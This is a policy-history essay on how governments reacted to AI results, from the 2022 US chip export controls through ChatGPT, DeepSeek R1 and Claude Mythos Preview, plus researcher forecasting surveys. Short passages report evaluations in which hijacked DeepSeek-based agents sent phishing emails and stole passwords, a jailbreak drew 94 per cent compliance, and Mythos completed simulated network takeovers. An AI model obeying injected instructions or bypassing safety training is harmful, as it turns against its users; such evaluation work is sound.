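Buchanan made that argument in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020, when he was a professor at Georgetown. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Majalla has reprinted in full, argued that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers were neglecting computing power. By OpenAI's count, the compute used for the largest AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Buchanan's main example of what computing power could do was GPT-3, which he said wrote stories that readers would struggle to recognise as machine-written.

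Buchanan noted that American companies dominated chip design software, that the leading chip factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips. He proposed that the United States and its allies consider restricting exports of chips or of the equipment. He preferred controls on equipment, because a ban on chips might protect Chinese manufacturers from foreign competition and help them in the long run.

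The article is valuable evidence because Buchanan published it two years before the rule, when he had no policy to defend. It shows that he already connected GPT-3, compute and export controls. It does not mention the scaling-laws paper, but that omission is unsurprising in a magazine for general readers.

In the White House, Buchanan worked with Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins, who he says shared his conviction. He credits Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with listening to the group while most officials were preoccupied with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Other departments then had to agree. Buchanan recalled that in one meeting a colleague addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the government dealt in practice. He came to think the delay was partly justified, because the government was about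 to cut off a country of more than a billion people from an important technology.

The policy became public in steps. In 2022 the Commerce Department sent letters to individual companies, including Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, restricting sales of particular AI chips to China. On 16 September, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the general rule three weeks later.

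| In force from | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for exporting certain chip-making equipment to China |
| 12 October 2022 | Licences for Americans who help certain Chinese plants to develop or make advanced chips |
| 21 October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips, for computers containing them, and for items bound for Chinese supercomputers |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defined an advanced plant as one that made logic chips of 16 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of refusal, while the bureau would judge those for plants owned by multinational companies case by case.

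The rule also covered chips made abroad. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) explains that it applied to leading graphics processors, which developers use to train neural networks, if they were made anywhere with American technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory therefore could not replace the supply from American exporters.

The bureau has since had to revise the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a later rule that changed the performance thresholds for AI chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wished the government had used the 2023 measure, based on performance density, from the start, and had acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors.

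### Which reasons the government gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) does not mention GPT-3 or language models in its opening explanation. The bureau said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said China was also using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and AI to monitor its citizens. The bureau noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it treated AI as a set of military and police applications, much as the Pentagon had since 2017.

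It also quoted the forecast in the intelligence agencies' April 2021 threat assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. A published assessment therefore helped justify the largest AI-related measure of the period, but as evidence about China's nuclear weapons.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had justified the controls by citing the chips' uses for nuclear weapons, "cryptologic modeling" (work on codes) and other purposes. He said that all of this was true and that the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI. He described the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, as a separate policy for securing supplies.

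He is recalling events he took part in, and he has reasons to remember them favourably. By late 2025 the scaling laws had held for five years, so an early belief in them looked like foresight. He also advises Anthropic, as he disclosed in the interview, and he credits the scaling-laws paper to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded that company. But he also acknowledged that the importance of compute was at the time a hypothesis he could not prove to anyone.

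Buchanan had been more guarded in December 2024, while he was still in office. Gregory Allen, who had written about China's Sputnik moment in 2017, asked him whether the coming of large general-purpose models had been on his mind in 2022. Buchanan restated his long-held belief in the importance of compute but declined to speak for other officials, because he had not had that conversation with them (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He added that the facts about China's military use of the chips were "kind of all you need". A year later he said that the papers had convinced others as well.

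Allen had pointed out that a government must state the reasons the law requires but need not list every reason its officials had. The omission of language models from the rule is therefore weak evidence that nobody was thinking about them. Buchanan's claim is also hard to disprove from official texts, so evidence from other officials at the time matters more.

The best such evidence is a remark by Chhabra, then the National Security Council's senior director for technology. On 30 September 2022, a week before the rule, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution asked him about the letter to Nvidia. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra said that the restrictions covered only the most advanced AI chips and that the administration was concerned about what some countries might do with them in modelling, in "large language models, but obviously, weapons development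 as well". This was two months before ChatGPT was released, when few people outside the field used the term "large language models".

Chhabra's remark shows that at least one more senior official connected the chips with language models before the rule came out. But he belonged to the same small group and did not name GPT-3, and by then several companies had built models of similar or greater size. Sullivan did not mention language models in his September speech. He listed AI with microelectronics and quantum computing, and attributed discoveries to better hardware, algorithms and datasets. Those are the three parts of Buchanan's triad, which may reflect the influence of Sullivan's staff, though it was also a common way of describing AI.

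Outside accounts agree about who was involved. Transformer, relaying a report in *WIRED*, traces the controls to Buchanan, Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the NSCAI, and says they had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. It does not establish what persuaded them. It also lists model weights among the items the 2022 rules covered, but the nine measures in the Commerce Department's summary do not include them.

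### Whether the rule needed GPT-3

Washington had begun trying to limit China's supercomputing and chip-making before OpenAI announced GPT-3. The bureau recalled in its rule that in February 2015 the government had restricted exports to four Chinese organisations whose supercomputers it believed were contributing to work on nuclear explosives. The government added five more supercomputing organisations in June 2019. In 2018 the Trump administration had also pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million chip-making machine to China.

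The 2022 rule was new mainly because it restricted chip sales to all of China based on the chips' performance, while earlier measures had mostly named particular buyers. Belief in scaling would explain this well, because if compute drives AI in general, a Chinese internet company with thousands of chips matters as much as a weapons laboratory. But the bureau gave another reason for restricting all buyers, saying that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so an exporter often cannot tell where a product will end up.

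The technical definition of the restricted chips is similarly ambiguous. Chhabra explained that the limits combined a chip's computing power with its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Training a large language model and simulating a nuclear explosion on a supercomputer both require fast connections because both spread the work over many processors, so the definition fits either concern.

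In December 2022, Lawfare interpreted the rule as a measure against AI and attributed the ban on graphics processors to their importance for deep learning. Deep learning also includes the image recognition used in surveillance and Project Maven, so this interpretation supports the claim that AI was a target, but not that GPT-3 played a special role.

The best-supported claim is that GPT-3 influenced Buchanan. There is fairly good evidence that his closest colleagues were concerned about language models, but only weak evidence that the controls would not have happened without GPT-3. Even by his own account, the scaling laws were the main thing that convinced him, and GPT-3 confirmed a belief he had been forming since about 2018. The two papers probably made a few well-placed people push harder, earlier and for a broader rule than they otherwise would have. Nobody has published the drafts or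 minutes that would show how much difference this made.

### What "unchanged" means

If Buchanan's account is even partly right, the claim that GPT-3 left American judgements unchanged needs qualifying. The published judgements in the threat assessments and defence strategies did not change. But the government's actions count as well as its documents, and the chip controls were a major change that Buchanan's article and Chhabra's remark link indirectly to GPT-3. It is therefore doubtful that GPT-3 left the government as a whole unchanged.

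The two facts are compatible because the interagency process did not require anyone to accept a new view of AI. Officials in other departments could support the controls because they already worried about nuclear weapons, surveillance and China's merging of civilian and military industry. Buchanan's group had to win agreement only on an action, and each department could have its own reasons for supporting it. The intelligence chiefs, by contrast, present a shared judgement, which a few convinced White House staff could not supply. The Pentagon's strategy of the same month kept to its "fast-follower" approach.

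The history of the controls also bears on the other explanations for the unchanged assessments. GPT-3 had no rival state behind it, but it influenced a measure against a rival because Buchanan asked what China could build with the same chips. Hands-on access probably did not persuade him, since he published his argument before he and his CSET colleagues spent six months testing GPT-3. The history fits better with the view that the results lacked a clear military use. The scaling argument may have convinced the people who proposed the controls, but the bureau justified them by citing weapons, and Buchanan himself thought those reasons sufficient.

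The rule left out the argument about AI. Allen suggested to Buchanan that allies might have been easier to persuade if the administration had explained the importance of compute in 2022, as it did in a national security memorandum two years later. Buchanan doubted that allies looked to dense regulations for such explanations. He pointed to Sullivan's speech and said that the Netherlands and Japan had joined in restricting equipment. The Cairo Review describes both countries as unwilling participants that still resist some of the controls.

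The belief also spread slowly within the American government. Buchanan said that some leaders at the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, which produces the annual threat assessment, came to understand the technology, and that the government's grasp of it improved during his four years there. But he described the government's capacity to understand emerging technologies as nascent. He thought the intelligence agencies needed a change as large as the one early in the Cold War, when the United States built new organisations to spy from space.

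## Later AI demonstrations that did move governments

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, when the chip controls were still new. Its model descended from GPT-3 and had extra training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People could use it without applying, writing code or paying. Governments responded to ChatGPT in ways they had not responded to GPT-3. They responded again when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. ChatGPT was open to everyone, R1 came from a rival state, and Mythos had a clear use in cyber attacks. If a single missing feature explains why the earlier results did not change assessments, these cases should help to show which one.

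### ChatGPT

The 2023 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* came too early to show much reaction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023) released it on 8 March but had closed it to new information on 18 January, seven weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In the technology section, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms for them. They also counted 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers in China and 128 in the United States. They did not mention generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in that section.

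Senators reacted sooner. On 19 April 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned three witnesses about military uses of AI (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Joe Manchin, the chair, said the "seeming overnight success" of systems like ChatGPT, together with the NSCAI's work, had "reinforced our instincts" that AI would be a game changer for the Pentagon. He had supported setting up the commission in 2018, so ChatGPT confirmed what he already thought, much as the dogfight had for Mark Esper. But it also made him want legislation, and he asked the witnesses to send ideas within 30 to 60 days so that Congress would not repeat its mistakes with the internet.

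Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former NSCAI commissioner, told senators that governments find AI hard to assess because the expertise is mostly in private companies and because AI lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that separate benign from malicious use. A missile silo is recognisable from space, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a chatbot or a hacking tool. Matheny wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. He also proposed that cloud providers check the identity of customers who train large models, and that intelligence agencies collect far more information on foreign AI developers.

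President Biden adopted a version of the reporting rule in an executive order that October. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. Matheny was one of many people pressing for such rules, so his testimony may not have caused the order. Still, within a year of ChatGPT's release, the government was requiring American laboratories to provide information about their models, which it had not done after GPT-3. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

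Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces, told the same hearing that nobody could yet use a leading language model on a secret or top-secret network. He had a commercial interest in the issue, but his point is awkward for the access view, because in the spring of 2023 Congress was taking language models seriously even though the public could use better ones than cleared analysts could use for intelligence work. Officials could, however, have tried ChatGPT at home.

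The senators' discussion of an American product soon turned to China. A group of AI experts had just signed a letter calling for a pause in development, and Senator Mike Rounds said the greater risk was pausing while competitors moved ahead. The witnesses agreed that a pause was impractical or unwise. Matheny thought a pause would be nearly impossible to verify between countries, but said the best argument for one was that it would give American laboratories time to stop rivals from stealing their models.

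The Pentagon followed in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI and guide its use. Her reasons, given in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), were that large language models were "growing in popularity, capability, and impact around the globe" and could write at a level of detail and apparent coherence that had previously needed a human author.

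But GPT-3 had already met that description in 2020, and the NSCAI's commissioners had told the government so in March 2021. Of the things Hicks listed, popularity had changed most since then. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon establishes Task Force Lima to study generative AI issues* also said the decision came "amid an explosion of public interest". Capability had changed too. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, which Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, credit with revealing the technology's potential to a global audience. There is no way to know how the Pentagon would have treated GPT-4 if only a few thousand developers had used it.

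According to DefenseScoop, Hicks told the task force to find out what the department was already doing with generative AI, analyse which missions and workflows it might suit, and recommend a long-term plan. The Pentagon had decided that the technology mattered before it knew what military uses it would have. Hicks also said that most commercial systems were not mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

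Caballero and Jenkins, who work at the US Air Force's graduate school, describe an uneven response across the armed services. The air force put a chatbot called NIPRGPT on designated unclassified systems, and one of its teams used language models to summarise mission reports for commanders, a job that otherwise took several people weeks. The Marine Corps built a planning assistant with the company Scale AI. The navy advised against using commercial models for operational work, and the Space Force temporarily banned generative AI for official purposes in October 2023 because of concerns about sensitive data.

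Caballero and Jenkins also describe Sable Spear, a 2019 intelligence operation that used generative AI to help identify people and companies involved in Chinese fentanyl trafficking. They do not describe the software in detail, and it may have had little in common with GPT-2. If they are right, though, some American intelligence officers had used generative AI years before ChatGPT, and the public threat assessments still left it out.

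Generative AI entered the assessment's technology section a year later, in the next edition of the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2024), which was released on 11 March 2024 and used information up to 22 January. The agencies reported that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence campaigns and that Russia might use it to reach Western audiences. They expected governments to use it against critics living abroad. They also said generative AI could help discover new technologies that make a country more competitive, and listed AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as possible unintended consequences.

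In the 2023 edition, the agencies predicted that governments would exploit "new and more intrusive technologies" for repression, especially automated surveillance. In the 2024 edition, they made nearly the same prediction but added generative AI. They also kept most of the wording of the opening judgement on technology, though they dropped a phrase about preventing dangerous outcomes. They had fitted generative AI into an existing account of what China and Russia do. According to The Cipher Brief's *U.S. Threat Assessment*, the agencies' chiefs testified that the rapid improvement of AI had raised the threat of disinformation, another familiar foreign threat.

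An American company made both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the agencies dealt with ChatGPT by writing about the foreigners who might use the technology. This casts doubt on the view that assessors passed over GPT-3 because an American company had made it. They could have written the same paragraphs in February 2022, nine months after Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown showed how GPT-3 could help a propagandist, though they might have had only a forecast to offer then. By 2024 they were reporting that China was experimenting with the technology.

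### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to the presidency. R1 was a language model that worked through problems step by step before answering, and anyone could download its weights. Within a week DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. The same day, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

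Members of Congress had two concerns, espionage and competition. In February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In April the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report calling the company a threat to national security. In May Beall told AI researchers that Chinese breakthroughs had "erased our lead" and that DeepSeek's models matched American capabilities from only months earlier at a tenth of the cost.

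Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group at the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to test advanced Chinese models and publish the results. On 30 September, CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the first comprehensive government assessment of the company's models against leading American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 from May and the newer V3.1 on 19 benchmarks, alongside three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic.

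The findings, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were much less alarming than Beall's account:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more.
- One American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
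- Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- With a common trick for getting around a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests. The American figure was 8 per cent.
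- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The cost figures do not flatly contradict Beall, because the evaluators measured what a customer pays for a given result and he did not specify what he was comparing. He also spoke in May, while the evaluators used American models up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Still, the evaluators gave officials their own tests of a rival's system, which they had lacked with Wu Dao 2.0.

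Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the results that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also referred to "adversary AI", a phrase that the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quoted near the top. LaHood told Axios that he hoped the evaluation would win support for the device ban, which had not passed eight months after he introduced it.

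Officials worried about DeepSeek even though its models were losing on most tests, because people were using them. According to NIST, downloads on model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. The starting point was low, but a free model can spread through American companies even if it is worse than what they could buy. Officials therefore had reason to worry about the security of software inside the United States as well as about Chinese progress, even if they did not believe that China was ahead.

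CAISI kept testing Chinese models after the alarm had faded. In November 2025 it examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. When it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it tried 31 known hijacking attacks on each model and reported how often the best of them worked. By 2026 a government office was measuring the American lead in months, whereas in 2021 senators had only Eric Schmidt's estimate that the United States led by a year or two.

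### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important systems first. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 as too risky in 2019, and governments had not reacted, but this time a government had its own people to check the claim.

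Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 as part of its response to the wave of interest that ChatGPT started. The institute had run the same kinds of cyber test on successive models since then, so when Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos, it could compare the model with its predecessors. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes disagreement over the model but says governments thought they needed independent verification. It presents the institute's task as finding out whether Mythos was a real step change, leaving aside Anthropic's motives.

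The institute used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, where one wrong turn can leave it stuck. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' blog summary of the results, reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to complete takeover, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

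A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts on each range, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the doubling on the first range could be partly luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is firmer, since no earlier model had completed that range.

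AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. According to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

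The comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that capability alone did not produce the reaction to Mythos. Anthropic's warning and its decision to withhold the model probably accounted for much of it. But neither would have produced a government finding without the institute, which let officials get a measurement from their own staff instead of having to either believe the company or ignore it.

The British response was prompt and well informed, but it consisted of testing and publication. It is still early to expect a changed threat assessment or defence strategy, especially in Washington. ODNI's 2026 assessment came out in March, before Anthropic's announcement. CAISI, the closest American equivalent of the British institute, was testing a Chinese model that April, part of the job the Action Plan had given it. The 2027 threat assessment will be the first that could take account of Mythos, and by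 then it will be hard to separate Mythos's effect from that of its successors.

### The cases side by side

The table lists these three cases alongside the earlier ones. "Mass public attention" means very large numbers of ordinary people used the system or followed the news about it. Outcomes are those for the government named in the first column.

| Case | Rival origin | Hands-on access for officials | Clear military or intelligence use | Mass public attention | Outcome |
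|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 (China) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably strengthened the case for the 2017 national plan |
| AlphaZero, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five (US) | No | No | By analogy only | No | No change traced in assessments |
| GPT-2, 2019 (US) | No | Yes, the full model from November 2019 | By analogy, to propaganda | No, brief headlines | At most a minor influence on laws about forged media |
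| GPT-3, 2020 (US) | No | For approved users at first | By analogy, to propaganda | No, mostly specialists | No change in assessments; some influence on the 2022 chip controls |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 (US) | No | Yes, DARPA ran it | Yes | No | Praise and continued funding; no change in assessments |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 (US and UK) | No | Yes, from July 2021 | No | No, brief headlines | No change traced in assessments |
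| Wu Dao 2.0, 2021 (US) | Yes | No | By analogy, as for GPT-3 | No | No change traced in assessments |
| Toxic-molecule paper, 2022 (US) | No | No | Yes | No | Interest from weapons-control specialists; no change in defence strategy |
| ChatGPT, 2022 (US) | No | Yes | Unclear at first | Yes | Task force, reporting rule, generative AI in the 2024 threat assessment |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 (US) | Yes | Yes | Indirect | Yes | Proposed device ban, an order to test Chinese models, regular testing |
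| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 (UK) | No | Yes, for AISI | Yes | Yes | Government tests and published findings; too early for assessments |

Whether a system came from a rival country cannot fully explain why governments responded to some AI systems and not others. ChatGPT and Mythos came from American companies and drew official responses in Washington and London, whereas Wu Dao 2.0 came from Beijing and left no clear trace in American documents. Origin did seem to affect how governments responded. American officials wanted to restrict DeepSeek and measure how far behind it was, but wanted to adopt ChatGPT's technology and limit its misuse.

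The access view does not easily explain GPT-2 or AlphaFold 2. It also does not easily explain AlphaGo's influence on Chinese officials, who could only watch the program play. ChatGPT fits the narrower version of the view, which requires a system to be as easy to try as TalktoTransformer and to write at least as well as GPT-3.

Military use most clearly fails to explain which AI demonstrations moved governments. AlphaDogfight had an obvious military use but did not change the official view of AI. After ChatGPT, the decision to act came first, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks then told a task force to look for uses. A clear use may still make a response faster and more precise, as it did with Mythos, because testers know what to measure when the danger is someone breaking into computer systems.

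Mass attention fits the cases best, because a visible official response followed every time it was present. It gives a senator a reason to hold a hearing and a deputy secretary a reason to write a memo, even if their own views of the technology have not changed. GPT-3 is the main exception. If Buchanan's account is right, a few well-placed officials used a specialist result to bring about the chip controls, the costliest measure on the list, when the public had hardly heard of large language models. Mass attention was therefore not necessary for action, though it may be necessary for a change that many agencies have to sign, such as a threat assessment.

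### What the comparison cannot settle

Eleven rows are too few to separate the effects of four features. If each feature is scored yes or no, with analogies and indirect uses counted as no, the rows cover nine of the sixteen possible combinations. No row has the most useful combination, a result that caught the public's attention but came from a friendly country, had no military use and was closed to officials. The features also tend to occur together. ChatGPT drew attention because anyone could use it, and DeepSeek drew more because it was both Chinese and free.

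The column on public attention also depends the most on judgement. GPT-2 and AlphaFold both made headlines, and if they count as famous, attention failed to move governments at least twice. Search traffic, user numbers and counts of news stories, gathered without reference to how governments responded, would give a fairer measure of fame than the response itself, which can easily bias the judgement.

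The table does not account for model quality. The later models were much better than the earlier ones, so a government that ignored GPT-3 and responded to GPT-4 may have been responding to a better model. The choice of cases is also biased, since ChatGPT, R1 and Mythos were included because governments reacted to them. A fair sample would also include GPT-5.5 and the many Chinese models that came out between Wu Dao 2.0 and R1.

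General alarm about AI was also rising throughout, and each government response made the next one easier. Britain could test Mythos because it had founded an institute after ChatGPT, and CAISI could test Kimi K2 Thinking within weeks because it had already evaluated DeepSeek. If DeepMind had first shown AlphaStar in 2026, some official body would probably have asked to evaluate the same program, because governments had changed.

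Government records would help settle the matter more than further cases would. The most direct evidence would be the classified threat assessments of 2019 to 2022 and their drafts. If a superior cut a paragraph on GPT-3 from a draft, that would show that analysts had noticed the result and that the obstacle was higher in the chain of command. American rules generally allow such papers to stay secret for 25 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s. The NSCAI's files could be released sooner, since a federal court ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission. They might show who chose the words "decades away", and whether anyone objected after reading the GPT-3 paper.

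Briefing logs could be used to test the access view, since they would show which officials saw a demonstration of GPT-3 and when. Those officials' later memos could then be compared with memos by colleagues who had not seen one. OpenAI and Microsoft presumably also know which government offices asked for accounts between 2020 and 2022. The number of requests would suggest whether officials tried the model and were unmoved or never asked to use it.

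Interviews could reveal what nobody wrote down, especially whether analysts saw American laboratories as outside their job. But people who dismissed GPT-3 in 2020 have since lived through ChatGPT and may remember having more foresight than they did. Interviewers would do best to ask what people thought at the time before showing them their own documents, and to include both the junior analysts who wrote the first drafts and the officials who signed them.

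## What an analyst in 2020 could have inferred

Defenders of the officials who left their assessments unchanged think the six results gave little warning of what followed, while critics think a careful reader could have foreseen much of it. Officials' memories of 2020 have probably shifted since, but AI researchers recorded some of their expectations at the time, and those forecasts bear directly on the dispute.

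### Surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest record from before the six results. It reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those contacted replied, giving 352 responses in May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do various things, and Grace and colleagues averaged the estimates into curves showing how the probability grew over time. The date usually quoted is when a curve reaches 50 per cent.

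On that measure, a machine would beat the best StarCraft players at least half the time by 2022, write a school history essay that earns high marks by 2026, and write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, so that date is rough.

The researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, by 2061. The NSCAI's view that breakthroughs in general AI were "decades away" therefore agreed with the middle of expert opinion. But the researchers also gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening within nine years, by 2025, which a forecast with only a middle date leaves out.

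The forecasts also varied with the wording of the question and with where respondents had studied. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, a logically similar question, the 50 per cent date was 122 years away. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. An official in Washington who consulted American-trained researchers would probably have heard the later date.

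In late 2019, after the release of GPT-2, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated many of the 2016 questions, publishing the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They calculated the 2016 dates differently, so their figures do not match the earlier ones. The forecast for folding laundry slipped from 2024 to 2026, and the forecast for automated telephone banking from 2022 to 2025. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved earlier, from 2059 to 2034. Translation slipped by a year, so the researchers had become much more optimistic about machine writing but not about language in general. These results came out in June 2022, but an analyst in 2020 could have asked a few of the researchers for their views.

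A third survey ran from June to August 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), its 738 respondents collectively gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2059, two years earlier than the 2016 forecast. The six results had hardly changed the experts' forecast. This does not prove that they ignored the evidence, since progress may have gone about as they expected. Still, officials who left their own long-range judgement unchanged were in line with the experts surveyed.

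*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The experts' date was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than the recalculated 2022 figure. The new survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two held similar opinions to the full group. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys, so the specialists revised their forecast at about the same time as governments revised their policies.

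### Forecasting contests

Unlike a questionnaire for researchers, a forecasting contest rewards accuracy. In August 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper, a research group at Berkeley offered prizes through the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting AI's scores on four tests. When the group published one of them, MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do.

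The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022, but a result published on the last day of that month raised it to 50.3 per cent. AI also beat their forecast on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, by about 11 percentage points. It did worse than they expected at recognising images altered to fool the software.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with events up to mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent, and the experts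 8.6 per cent. Across four AI measures, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

An intelligence agency that had hired the best generalist forecasters would therefore have underestimated how capable AI would be in 2022, even though GPT-3 was already public. Experts did better, though not well. Later forecasts came closer, but some were still too low. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. On Cybench, which tests hacking, the forecast was about 20 points too low. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March the prediction already looked too low.

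The table compares some of the 2016 survey's dates with events.

| Task | 50% date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Late; researchers asked in late 2019 expected it in 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Late; researchers asked in 2023 still expected it in the future |
| Beat the best StarCraft players at least half the time | 2022 | Nearly met in 2019; AlphaStar reached the top league but could not beat the very best |
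| Write a school history essay worth high marks | 2026 | Early, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Probably early; AI reached gold standard in the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by mid-2026; whether this counts as routine is open to dispute |

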